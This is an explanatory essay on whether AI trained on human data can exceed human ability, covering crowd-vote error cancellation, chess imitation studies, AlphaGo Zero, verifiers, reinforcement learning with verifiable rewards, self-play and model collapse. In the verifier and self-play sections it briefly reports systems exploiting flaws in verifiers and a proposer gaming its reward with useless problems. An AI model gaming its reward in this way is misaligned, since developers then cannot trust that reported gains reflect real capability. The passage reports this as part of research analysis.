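### Mistakes that cancel out

Suppose that 101 judges vote on a yes-or-no question, and that each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has probability

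$$\sum_{j=51}^{101}\binom{101}{j}(0.6)^j(0.4)^{101-j} \approx 0.98.$$

The group's majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time, although no member is right more than 60 per cent of the time. If the judges all learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single judge.

Even a slight correlation between judges' votes makes the majority much less reliable. *Odds Law* (2026) estimates that $n$ judges whose votes have correlation $\gamma$ are equivalent to about $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, the 101 judges are equivalent to about nine, and a majority of nine is right about 73 per cent of the time. The harm comes from questions on which a common influence makes each judge more likely to be wrong than right, because adding judges then makes the majority less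 accurate. If each of the 101 were right 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 2 per cent of the time.

A language model can reproduce the result of such a vote among the people it learned from. A setting called temperature controls how it chooses between continuations. At temperature 1 it picks each continuation as often as it predicts people would, while near zero it almost always picks the most likely one. If 60 per cent of chess players would find the right move in some position, the model finds it 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and nearly always near zero.

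Zhang and colleagues tested this with about a billion human games played in 2023 on the chess website Lichess. They trained separate small models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data was text listing each game's moves and result, without the rules or board positions, and the models got no reward for winning. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

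At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. At high temperatures they did not exceed their caps. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the low temperature kept the model from making the sort of blunder weak players make.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player is not a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The better players all lack the same knowledge, so a vote among them can't supply it. The moves that players chose in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose, which supports this explanation. That measurement mostly covers openings and endgames, because almost every middlegame position is unique.

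The result is real but modest. The models exceeded a limit that the experimenters had imposed, and 1500 is an ordinary amateur's rating. According to the paper, removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger gain in a more artificial setting. They invented a world of fictional people and places, and had simulated experts write about it. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their errors differed, so the right answer was still the most common.

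Real errors are rarely so scattered. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that a human crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen member is often modest. Language models are even more alike than this might suggest. When the models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that more capable models share more of their errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a mathematical model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models, to show that shared errors leave some error in a committee's decisions however large it grows.

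These studies examine votes among models. A single model that learns from millions of people draws on more varied views than such a vote does, so the studies mainly weaken the case that a group of similar models could correct its own errors by voting.

### Knowledge that no one person holds

On 98.4 per cent of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote provided no way to tell which model to believe. Human writing often contains a clue about whom to believe, because people tend to write about what they know.

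Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent of the time in the other's, so each averages 60 per cent over both fields. If each writes 90 per cent of the text about their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that imitates this text perfectly is right on legal questions $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=84$ per cent of the time, and the same goes for medicine. The model therefore beats both of them overall, at temperature 1 and without any vote. The theorem about averages doesn't apply because it assumes that the doctor answers as many legal questions as the lawyer.

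Abreu and colleagues prove that with two experts $a$ and $b$, an imitator can beat both in this way only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the score that expert $a$ would get on question $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ is the chance that $a$ wrote the text about it. Whoever writes more about a subject must tend to be the one who knows more about it. In their invented world, experts who knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model, provided there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

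Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that an imitator will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. The quality of its answers therefore depends on how much the people who write about a subject know, and on conspiracy theories, the people who write the most may know the least.

In the example of the lawyer and the doctor, somebody already knew each answer. It is harder to answer a question that nobody could answer alone. If one person knows who composed an opera and another knows where that composer was born, neither can say where the opera's composer was born without the other's help. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly. On two-step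 questions that combined the knowledge of two experts, it got only 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that guessed from simple associations. Its score rose above 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step.

A model can therefore contain both halves of an answer and still fail to combine them. Writing out the step helps because it splits one question that no expert could answer into two that somebody could. This suggests that long chains of reasoning may help newer models use what they already contain. Abreu and colleagues do not cover "skill discovery", which means learning an ability that none of the experts has.

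Cunningham distinguishes several grades of superhuman performance. A system might beat the average person, the best single person, or whichever person is best on each question. Cancelling errors and matching questions to specialists can achieve the first two. To beat the best person on every question, an imitator has to combine facts, as in the opera example, or find something in the data that its authors missed.

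### Text that depends on the world

Much of what people write records what happened in the world. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, and a table of share prices reports what a market did. To predict such text perfectly, a model would need to know more than the person who typed it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a forum post, gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. A person may have put the moves online, but a model would have to play at Stockfish's level to predict them well. The post suggests thinking of the internet as the work of the entire universe, not only of the people who typed it.

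In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further and argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, even when the writer made it up. Someone can easily multiply two primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. Authors also spend hours or days on passages that a model must predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. And just as an actress can play a fool without being one, a predictor that can foresee a person's mistakes need not be prone to them itself.

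*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website on AI risk, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late sixteenth century without finding the law behind its motion. In the example, a model whose training data stop in 1601 has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Training would strengthen any part of the network that helped it work out how planets move, whether or not Brahe knew how they did.

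This is all consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the regularity was already in Brahe's numbers. Machines have long found more modest regularities. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas made better clinical judgements than experts when both had the same few facts about each patient.

A model may not acquire an ability even if training would reward it. The same website acknowledges that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Predicting results sections has also proved difficult. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the outcomes of real experiments in the natural sciences. They were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for human experts, so the best models were slightly ahead. But the experts were much better at judging when their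 predictions were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on outcomes they thought unpredictable to about 80 per cent on those they thought most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however confident they were.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could pick which of two research ideas would work better. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. The paper attributes this to a failure to elicit the models' abilities.

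Such failures might occur because neural networks can only blend the examples they have seen. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tests this with a task where blending provably gives the wrong answer. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, still learned the rule. According to the paper, transformers often do blend examples when that is good enough. The result removes one argument for a fixed ceiling, but a small constructed task can't show how often large models go beyond blending in practice.

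### Better than people, or better at portraying them?

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a forum post whose title uses slang for runaway self-improvement, accepts that a large enough model could become superhuman at prediction. The post argues that the model would use this ability to simulate ordinary people. It might portray an average person better than any novelist or actor could, but the person it portrayed would still be average. Its training data would contain no work by anyone with an IQ of 1000 for it to imitate.

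The post allows for some progress beyond the data. A model might write in a single pass the kind of text that groups of clever people produce over many drafts, and it might extrapolate from the cleverest people to someone a little cleverer. The author guesses that this could reach an IQ of about 240. But extrapolation gets harder with distance, and people do it badly, as films about geniuses show.

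To go further, these simulated geniuses would have to write a new internet for the next model to learn from. The author reckons that if they were 2.4 times as capable as the average person, the next model would need 2.4 times as much text, and each word would take 2.4 times as much computation. The total computation would be nearly six times what it took to simulate the writing of the first internet, not counting any experiments, and it would rise again at every later stage. These figures are only illustrative, because IQ ranks people against one another, and a score of 240 doesn't mean 2.4 times the ability of a score of 100.

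Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay agreed that prediction is not capped at human level, but objected to his claim that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human" because it compares a task with a level of performance. A human brain also has to predict what its eyes will register next, which nobody could ever do perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel between people and language models. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.

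That narrower claim is hard to dispute, but we can infer little from it about how far a particular model will get. Most text is ordinary, so a network of limited size may reduce its errors more by learning how people chat than by learning to factor large numbers.

The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky is describing what a network might have to work out internally, while the reply is about what it writes when asked a question. Cunningham shows how a model could learn something people don't know and still give the answers they would give. Suppose it had picked up a pattern in the movements of Venus that no astronomer knew. If someone asked it where Venus would be on 16 June, the most likely continuation would be an astronomer's answer, including the astronomer's error. If the prompt instead began "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely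 continuation would be the true position.

Training on people's judgements instead of their writing is one way to get better work from a model, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. In one experiment that Cunningham describes, a model learned from human ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. The comparison may overstate the model's ability, since the human writers might not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. Training on human ratings is also limited by what people can check.

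A later postscript to *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* makes an exception for mathematics, simulated environments and perhaps programming, where answers can be checked quickly and reliably. It says this is unlikely to extend to enough of science for a runaway, and that machines might far surpass human mathematicians long before they do the same in fields where checking takes years.

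## Can a machine teach itself once human examples run out?

Where a computer can check answers quickly and reliably, a system doesn't need people to show it what a good answer looks like. It can produce its own examples in a loop:

1. The system proposes one or more answers to a problem.
2. It searches, which means spending extra computation to compare, extend and correct its proposals until it has something better than its first guess.
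3. A verifier checks the result.
4. Developers train the system on the answers that passed, so that its first guesses improve.
5. The improved system starts again with new proposals.

Distillation trains a network to immediately produce answers that took a long search or a stronger model to find. The loop works only if search finds better answers than the network's immediate guesses and the verifier can identify them.

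### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's original AlphaGo started by imitating the moves of human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with a neural network that had random parameters, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network takes a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the result, where $+1$ is a win for the player to move and $-1$ is a loss.

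To choose a move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation looked ahead along one line of play. At every position on the way, it followed the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+U(a),\qquad U(a)\propto\frac{p_a}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move $a$, and $N(a)$ is the number of times they tried it. The bonus $U$ steers the search towards moves to which the network gives a high probability, but it shrinks with each try, so the search soon turns away from a move that looked good but leads to bad positions. The share of simulations that went through each move then becomes that move's new probability, $\pi_a$. The new probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's original ones.

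AlphaGo Zero played whole games against itself in this way, and the rules decided the winner, $z=\pm1$. Training then adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term falls as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second falls as its first guesses come closer to the search's results. The last term keeps the parameters small so that the network doesn't just memorise its games. A better network made the next searches stronger, which gave it better moves to learn from.

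After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had used human games in its training and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

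The final network had learned to play strongly even without search. Its rating was 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. That is just below the first AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, the same network reached 5,185.

Another network of the same design, trained on expert human moves, was better at predicting what experts would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of self-training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn "ladders", long chains of captures that human beginners learn early.

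*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. The program, AlphaZero, overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. It won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from being better at choosing which positions to examine.

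AlphaZero could learn chess in four hours because it played games very quickly, but it still needed a great many of them. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, and played 44 million in its full nine hours of training. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

Go and chess have other features that most subjects lack. Their rules are exact, so a program can simulate any move accurately. Every game ends with a clear result, and self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A doctor choosing a treatment can't simulate the patient exactly or try 1,600 alternatives, and may never learn whether another treatment would have worked better. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) said they hoped to extend the method to other "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

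### What a verifier is worth

A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations. Finding the right one by trial can take hours, but anyone can test a given combination in seconds. Many problems in mathematics and programming are also much easier to check than to solve. Someone looking for a proof has many possible next steps at every line, and nearly all paths lead nowhere. A proof checker only has to confirm that each line follows from the earlier ones.

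Checking an answer isn't always easier than finding one. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can see who won a game, but checking that a move was the best one requires considering nearly every way the game could continue. AlphaGo Zero could learn just from who won because it could average over millions of games.

When checking is cheap, a model can learn even from problems that it nearly always gets wrong. Suppose it succeeds once in 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is

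$$1-0.99^{300}\approx0.95.$$

So with a perfect verifier, 300 attempts will usually produce a right answer to train on. Now suppose that the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong, and 99 of the wrong ones pass. The developers keep 199 answers, and about half of them are wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$ and the verifier passes a wrong answer with probability $f$, the share of right answers among those that pass is

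$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The same verifier would be adequate for easier problems. If the model were right half the time, only about 1 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong. If it solved a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, about 99 per cent would be wrong. A verifier therefore has to be more reliable for harder problems, which is a problem for a system meant to go beyond what its makers can do. Systems under strong optimisation also tend to exploit flaws in the verifier, so the error rate can rise during training.

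Repeated attempts alone can solve only a limited range of problems, even with a perfect verifier. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it needs about three million attempts for a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once. Bootstrapping can go far only if training on solved problems raises the model's odds on harder ones, from one in a million to, say, one in 100. AlphaGo Zero's training did this. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it also happens with language models.

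### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Developers call their version of the loop reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common form, named GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the verifier gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage,

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.

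Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this kind of training gives a model no new abilities. They compared models before and after training using pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A single attempt measures how reliably a model solves problems, while hundreds of attempts give an idea of which problems it can solve at all.

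The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised success at the first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

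On this view, reinforcement learning only "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to give good answers that it could already produce. Yue and colleagues found that a base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although they checked only two problems. Learning from a stronger model did extend what a student model could solve. If the loop could only sharpen, it would be limited to what the model had learned in pretraining, most of which came from people.

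But saying an answer was "already in" the base model may mean very little, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. AlphaGo Zero's network played at random before training, so it could in theory have played a perfect game then, though nobody would have seen one in any practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept that success after an astronomical number of attempts would prove nothing, but they reply that the base models succeeded in 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number.

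The best-known counterclaim comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises the claim that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested models from both sides and found weaker evidence than there had seemed to be that base models overtake trained ones. Only one of nine public models met a proper statistical standard, and it did so narrowly. None met it after a correction for the number of models tested. Limits on answer length had also distorted some comparisons. In one case, the base model ran out of space in 30.6 per cent of its answers and the trained model in 12.2 per cent, and the scoring counted unfinished answers as wrong.

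With a longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two small models, including ProRL's, did fall behind their shared base model at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two larger models did not fall behind. In Yang's separate training runs, the models trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

Yang found that the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Training made most hard problems easier, but on 2 to 3 per cent of the hard ones the base model could solve, the trained model got stuck repeating a single wrong answer. These few problems accounted for the trained model's whole loss to the base model when both had many attempts. A problem with a 1 per cent chance of being solved per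 attempt has a 92 per cent chance of being solved within 256 attempts. If training cuts the chance per attempt to 0.01 per cent, the chance within 256 attempts falls to 2.5 per cent.

Much of the other evidence on this question is thin. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand", but its own test had only 30 problems, and the first-attempt gain of 2.1 percentage points amounts to less than one problem. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) cites a stronger hint of sharpening, a result in which even spurious rewards improved a model's mathematics. Such rewards can hardly have taught the model new mathematics, so they must have brought out ability it already had.

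The best evidence for new abilities comes from a small artificial world that Abdulsalam and colleagues built so they could inspect everything the model was trained on. They trained a model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "dff" with "b". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter, whatever steps it took. They limited the length of its answers, which made the harder problems impossible to solve by applying one rule at a time.

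The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" directly. Nobody had shown it these merged steps, and it reused them on later problems. An existing language model with four billion parameters behaved similarly when the researchers trained it to simplify logic circuits.

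Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simpler method that trains only on successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, because successful attempts can contain invalid steps, and the model copied those too. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that appear mostly in failures.

The difference between sharpening and a new ability is also less clear in long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 90 per cent of the time, it finishes without an error about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it does so 60 per cent of the time. A slight improvement on single steps can therefore look like a new ability to someone who needs the whole task done.

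*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which take an action, see the result and then act again. The trained agents, unlike the models that Yue and colleagues examined, beat their base models at every number of attempts tested. But most of their individual actions were no better. On a programming task, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8 per cent of situations, compared with 67.3 per cent after a deliberately inserted mistake. The agents had mainly learned to recover from errors, and their advantage shrank or disappeared when they had few turns to do so. *KARL* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning let an agent solve tasks it had never solved before.

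Reinforcement learning can produce working procedures that the base model would almost never have found, but in these experiments it built them from parts the base model already had. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites research in which models that lacked certain reasoning habits gained less from identical training, but gained more after extra pretraining on text rich in those habits. Most of the studies used small public models, whereas the leading developers train far larger ones for much longer.

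### Setting its own problems

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, because all the rewards are zero and so are all the advantages. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model would need to learn from exactly these problems to extend its range. They had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near the edge of each model's ability, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. The share of problems that the models could solve in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points without the teacher.

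A few good hints can help a lot, but these hints came from outside the system. A model without outside help would have to work up to hard problems on its own, for example by inventing problems of intermediate difficulty. *Absolute Zero* (2025) does this with computer programs, using one language model to both propose and solve the problems. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. The system discards programs that fail to run, look unsafe or give different outputs on different runs.

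People supply neither the problems nor the answers at this stage. The system gets the correct answers by running the code. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage, because the system starts with a pretrained language model, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes such systems in general terms. The solver earns rewards for right answers, the proposer earns them for problems the solver finds hard, and a "data gate" decides which problems enter the training set. So far the results have been disappointing over long runs. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that these methods improve quickly but become unstable after a few rounds, as the proposer drifts towards problems that are trivial or impossible. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the proposer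 learns to collect its reward with artificially complicated problems that are useless for learning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the default whenever either the data gate or the check on answers fails.

Go avoided this difficulty because a stronger opponent sets harder problems, and solving them means playing better Go. In other fields, a problem can be hard without being worth learning from. A program that shuffles a list 40 times is hard to follow by hand, but a model that learns to follow it hasn't learned much about programming. A person or another system has to judge which problems are worth setting, because a computer can't determine that by running the programs.

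Other researchers have tried to train models without an outside check on the answers. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) describes several such methods, including rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Majority voting fails when most of the answers share a mistake, and training then makes the mistake more common.

### Model collapse

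In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each model learns from the unchecked output of the one before. Genewein and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such naive training makes performance level off and can even make it decline. Researchers call the decline model collapse, and for a while people often cited it as proof that synthetic data could never replace human text.

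One cause is that rare words can disappear by chance. Suppose that a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and that each new model learns word frequencies from 1,000 words written by the last one. The chance that the word is missing from the first sample is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. A model whose sample lacks the word will never write it, so the loss is permanent. After ten generations the word will have disappeared in about 84 per cent of cases. Real models learn from far more text, but that text also contains far rarer things that can be lost, such as unusual facts, minority opinions and clever solutions that hardly anyone thinks of.

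Mixing in real data prevents this decay. If half of every training set is the original text, the word always makes up at least one in 2,000 of the words in each set, so a chance loss in one generation is no longer permanent. But mixing in real data doesn't by itself make any model better than the original text.

Filtering can make a model better. In the earlier example, only about three of the 300 attempts are right, and a verifier picks them out, so the next model learns from much better material than the last one typically produced. But filtering can still lose rare things. A mild case occurred in Yang's study, where the model got stuck on one wrong answer to some problems even though the verifier rewarded only correct answers.

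A loop's target also matters. One method, SPIN, trains a language model to tell its own earlier answers from human ones and to produce answers more like the human ones. The survey on recursive self-improvement notes that this provably leads the model towards the human data it started from. SPIN is self-play in a sense, but it can't be expected to surpass people.

Genewein and colleagues think that search followed by distillation may supply enough good data that running out of human text would slow progress rather than stop it. They also see an obstacle, which is that the gains from extra thinking eventually level off in today's models. In Go, search added more than 2,000 rating points to an already strong network, but a language model has much less to distil if its longer reasoning is barely better than its first guess.

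### Where a dependable verifier exists

Subjects differ a great deal in how much of an answer a machine can check, and few of them resemble Go.

| Subject | What can check an answer | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Nothing, if the aim is to win |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what they intended, and whether it is worth proving |
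| Programming | Tests, measured speed, sometimes a formal proof | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Engineering | Simulations, then prototypes | How far to trust a simulation of an unfamiliar design |
| Biology and medicine | Experiments and trials, often slow | Which outcomes matter, and whether a result applies more widely |
| History, law and public policy | Quotations, dates and calculations | Most of the conclusion |

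The loop is strongest in the first few rows, which helps explain why the formal proofs of 2026 came in mathematics rather than history. But people still choose most of the questions, and even a flawless proof is of little use if it proves the wrong statement.

Programming is slightly further down because a test suite checks only a sample of a program's behaviour, so a program can pass every test and fail on the first unusual input. In laboratory science, an experiment can be an excellent verifier, but one result may take months, so a model can't make 300 attempts as it can in mathematics.

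In the last row, the reward has to come from human judgement or from a model that imitates it, so a system can improve only as far as people can check its work. Learning to reason carefully in mathematics might also help it write better history, although Scale AI's Rane warned that such training carries over only partly. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on objective answers a "bottleneck of verifiability".

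Genewein and colleagues call the lack of a good test of general intelligence above human level the Evaluation Problem. A self-improving system needs frequent, detailed feedback on whether each change has made it more capable overall, but fixed benchmarks quickly stop being useful under strong optimisation. They warn that self-improvement may stall or degenerate without better measures.

They suggest two ways forward. AI systems could build new tests as fast as they outgrow the old ones, for example by competing against one another or by having one system set problems for another. Absolute Zero uses a similar approach, and the same question would arise of which problems are worth solving. The alternative is to judge a system by an open-ended goal that would take general intelligence to achieve, such as scientific progress. Such a goal is much harder to meet by accident, but the feedback would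 be rare and noisy. AlphaGo Zero got a clear result within minutes, at the end of each game, whereas it may take years to establish whether a new scientific theory is any good.

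## Can a machine form concepts that no human has formed?

A verifier can only choose among ideas a system has already proposed. A program that searches for formulas built from addition and multiplication will never produce a sine curve, however well it tests its answers, because no finite formula of that kind gives one. If AI systems can only rearrange concepts they learned from people, better checking won't help with questions those concepts can't answer. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) credits the philosopher Immanuel Kant with the idea that a new concept does more than summarise a familiar pattern, because it lets people think about things they couldn't think about before.

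It is hard to say what counts as a new concept. Kepler took an old concept, the ellipse, and applied it to the orbits of planets. Einstein built general relativity on a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had already worked out. If both men only rearranged old concepts, a system can make major discoveries by rearrangement. If either formed a new concept, we need to know what he did that a machine can't.

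### The abstraction barrier

The "abstraction barrier" is Genewein and colleagues' name for the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones. They credit it to Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, whose own argument covers all computation. A computer works with symbols, but nothing in the physics of a chip makes one voltage a 1 and another a 0. Someone has to decide which physical states count as which symbols. Lerchner argues that only an agent with experience of the world can do this, so computation alone can't discover a basic concept. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) calls such an agent a mapmaker, and notes that Lerchner was mainly arguing against the claim that computers could be conscious.

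Genewein and colleagues apply the idea to current models, though they treat all of it as an open question. Models learned concepts such as force and causality by reading, after people had extracted them from observation, and on this view models have no mechanism for finding such concepts from scratch. Their rapid progress on exams and benchmarks would then reflect mastery of material that people had already defined and could check, so progress might slow past human level. Anything superhuman about them would come from speed and memory. To go further, a system would have to form stable new concepts from raw sensor data.

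If computation can't produce new concepts, cameras and robots won't help, since a computer would still process whatever they recorded. But if the limit comes from training on text, another kind of training might remove it.

The thought experiment about a model that has read only pre-Newtonian science doesn't settle which it is, because any person with the same library would probably fail too. A community of scientists needed more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, and they built new instruments along the way. A fairer comparison would give many copies of the machine plenty of time and the chance to make observations.

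### Einstein's jump

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a more specific account of what machines lack, based on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. If you know that every bean in a bag is white, you can deduce that the next one you draw will be white. If you have drawn many beans and they were all white, you may conclude by induction that every bean in the bag is white. If you find some white beans next to the bag, you may guess by abduction that they came from it. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, and that explanation may be a rule that nobody has thought of before.

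Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but that nothing in their structure allows abduction. The test case is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, to about one part in a billion. The only known discrepancy was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors left to reduce. It couldn't have deduced general relativity either, because that theory's starting assumptions didn't follow from Newton's theory.

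Einstein began by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down. A physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor together, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that no local experiment can distinguish gravity from acceleration, which is the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached it by simulating a bodily experience, whereas a language model has only the words. The proposed remedy is a world model, a learned simulator in which an agent can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift, and see what happens.

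Zahavy allows that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could do much of the rest. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had equations very close to the final ones of general relativity, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Finding the mistake took two years. Such a model could plausibly find errors like this and derive the theory.

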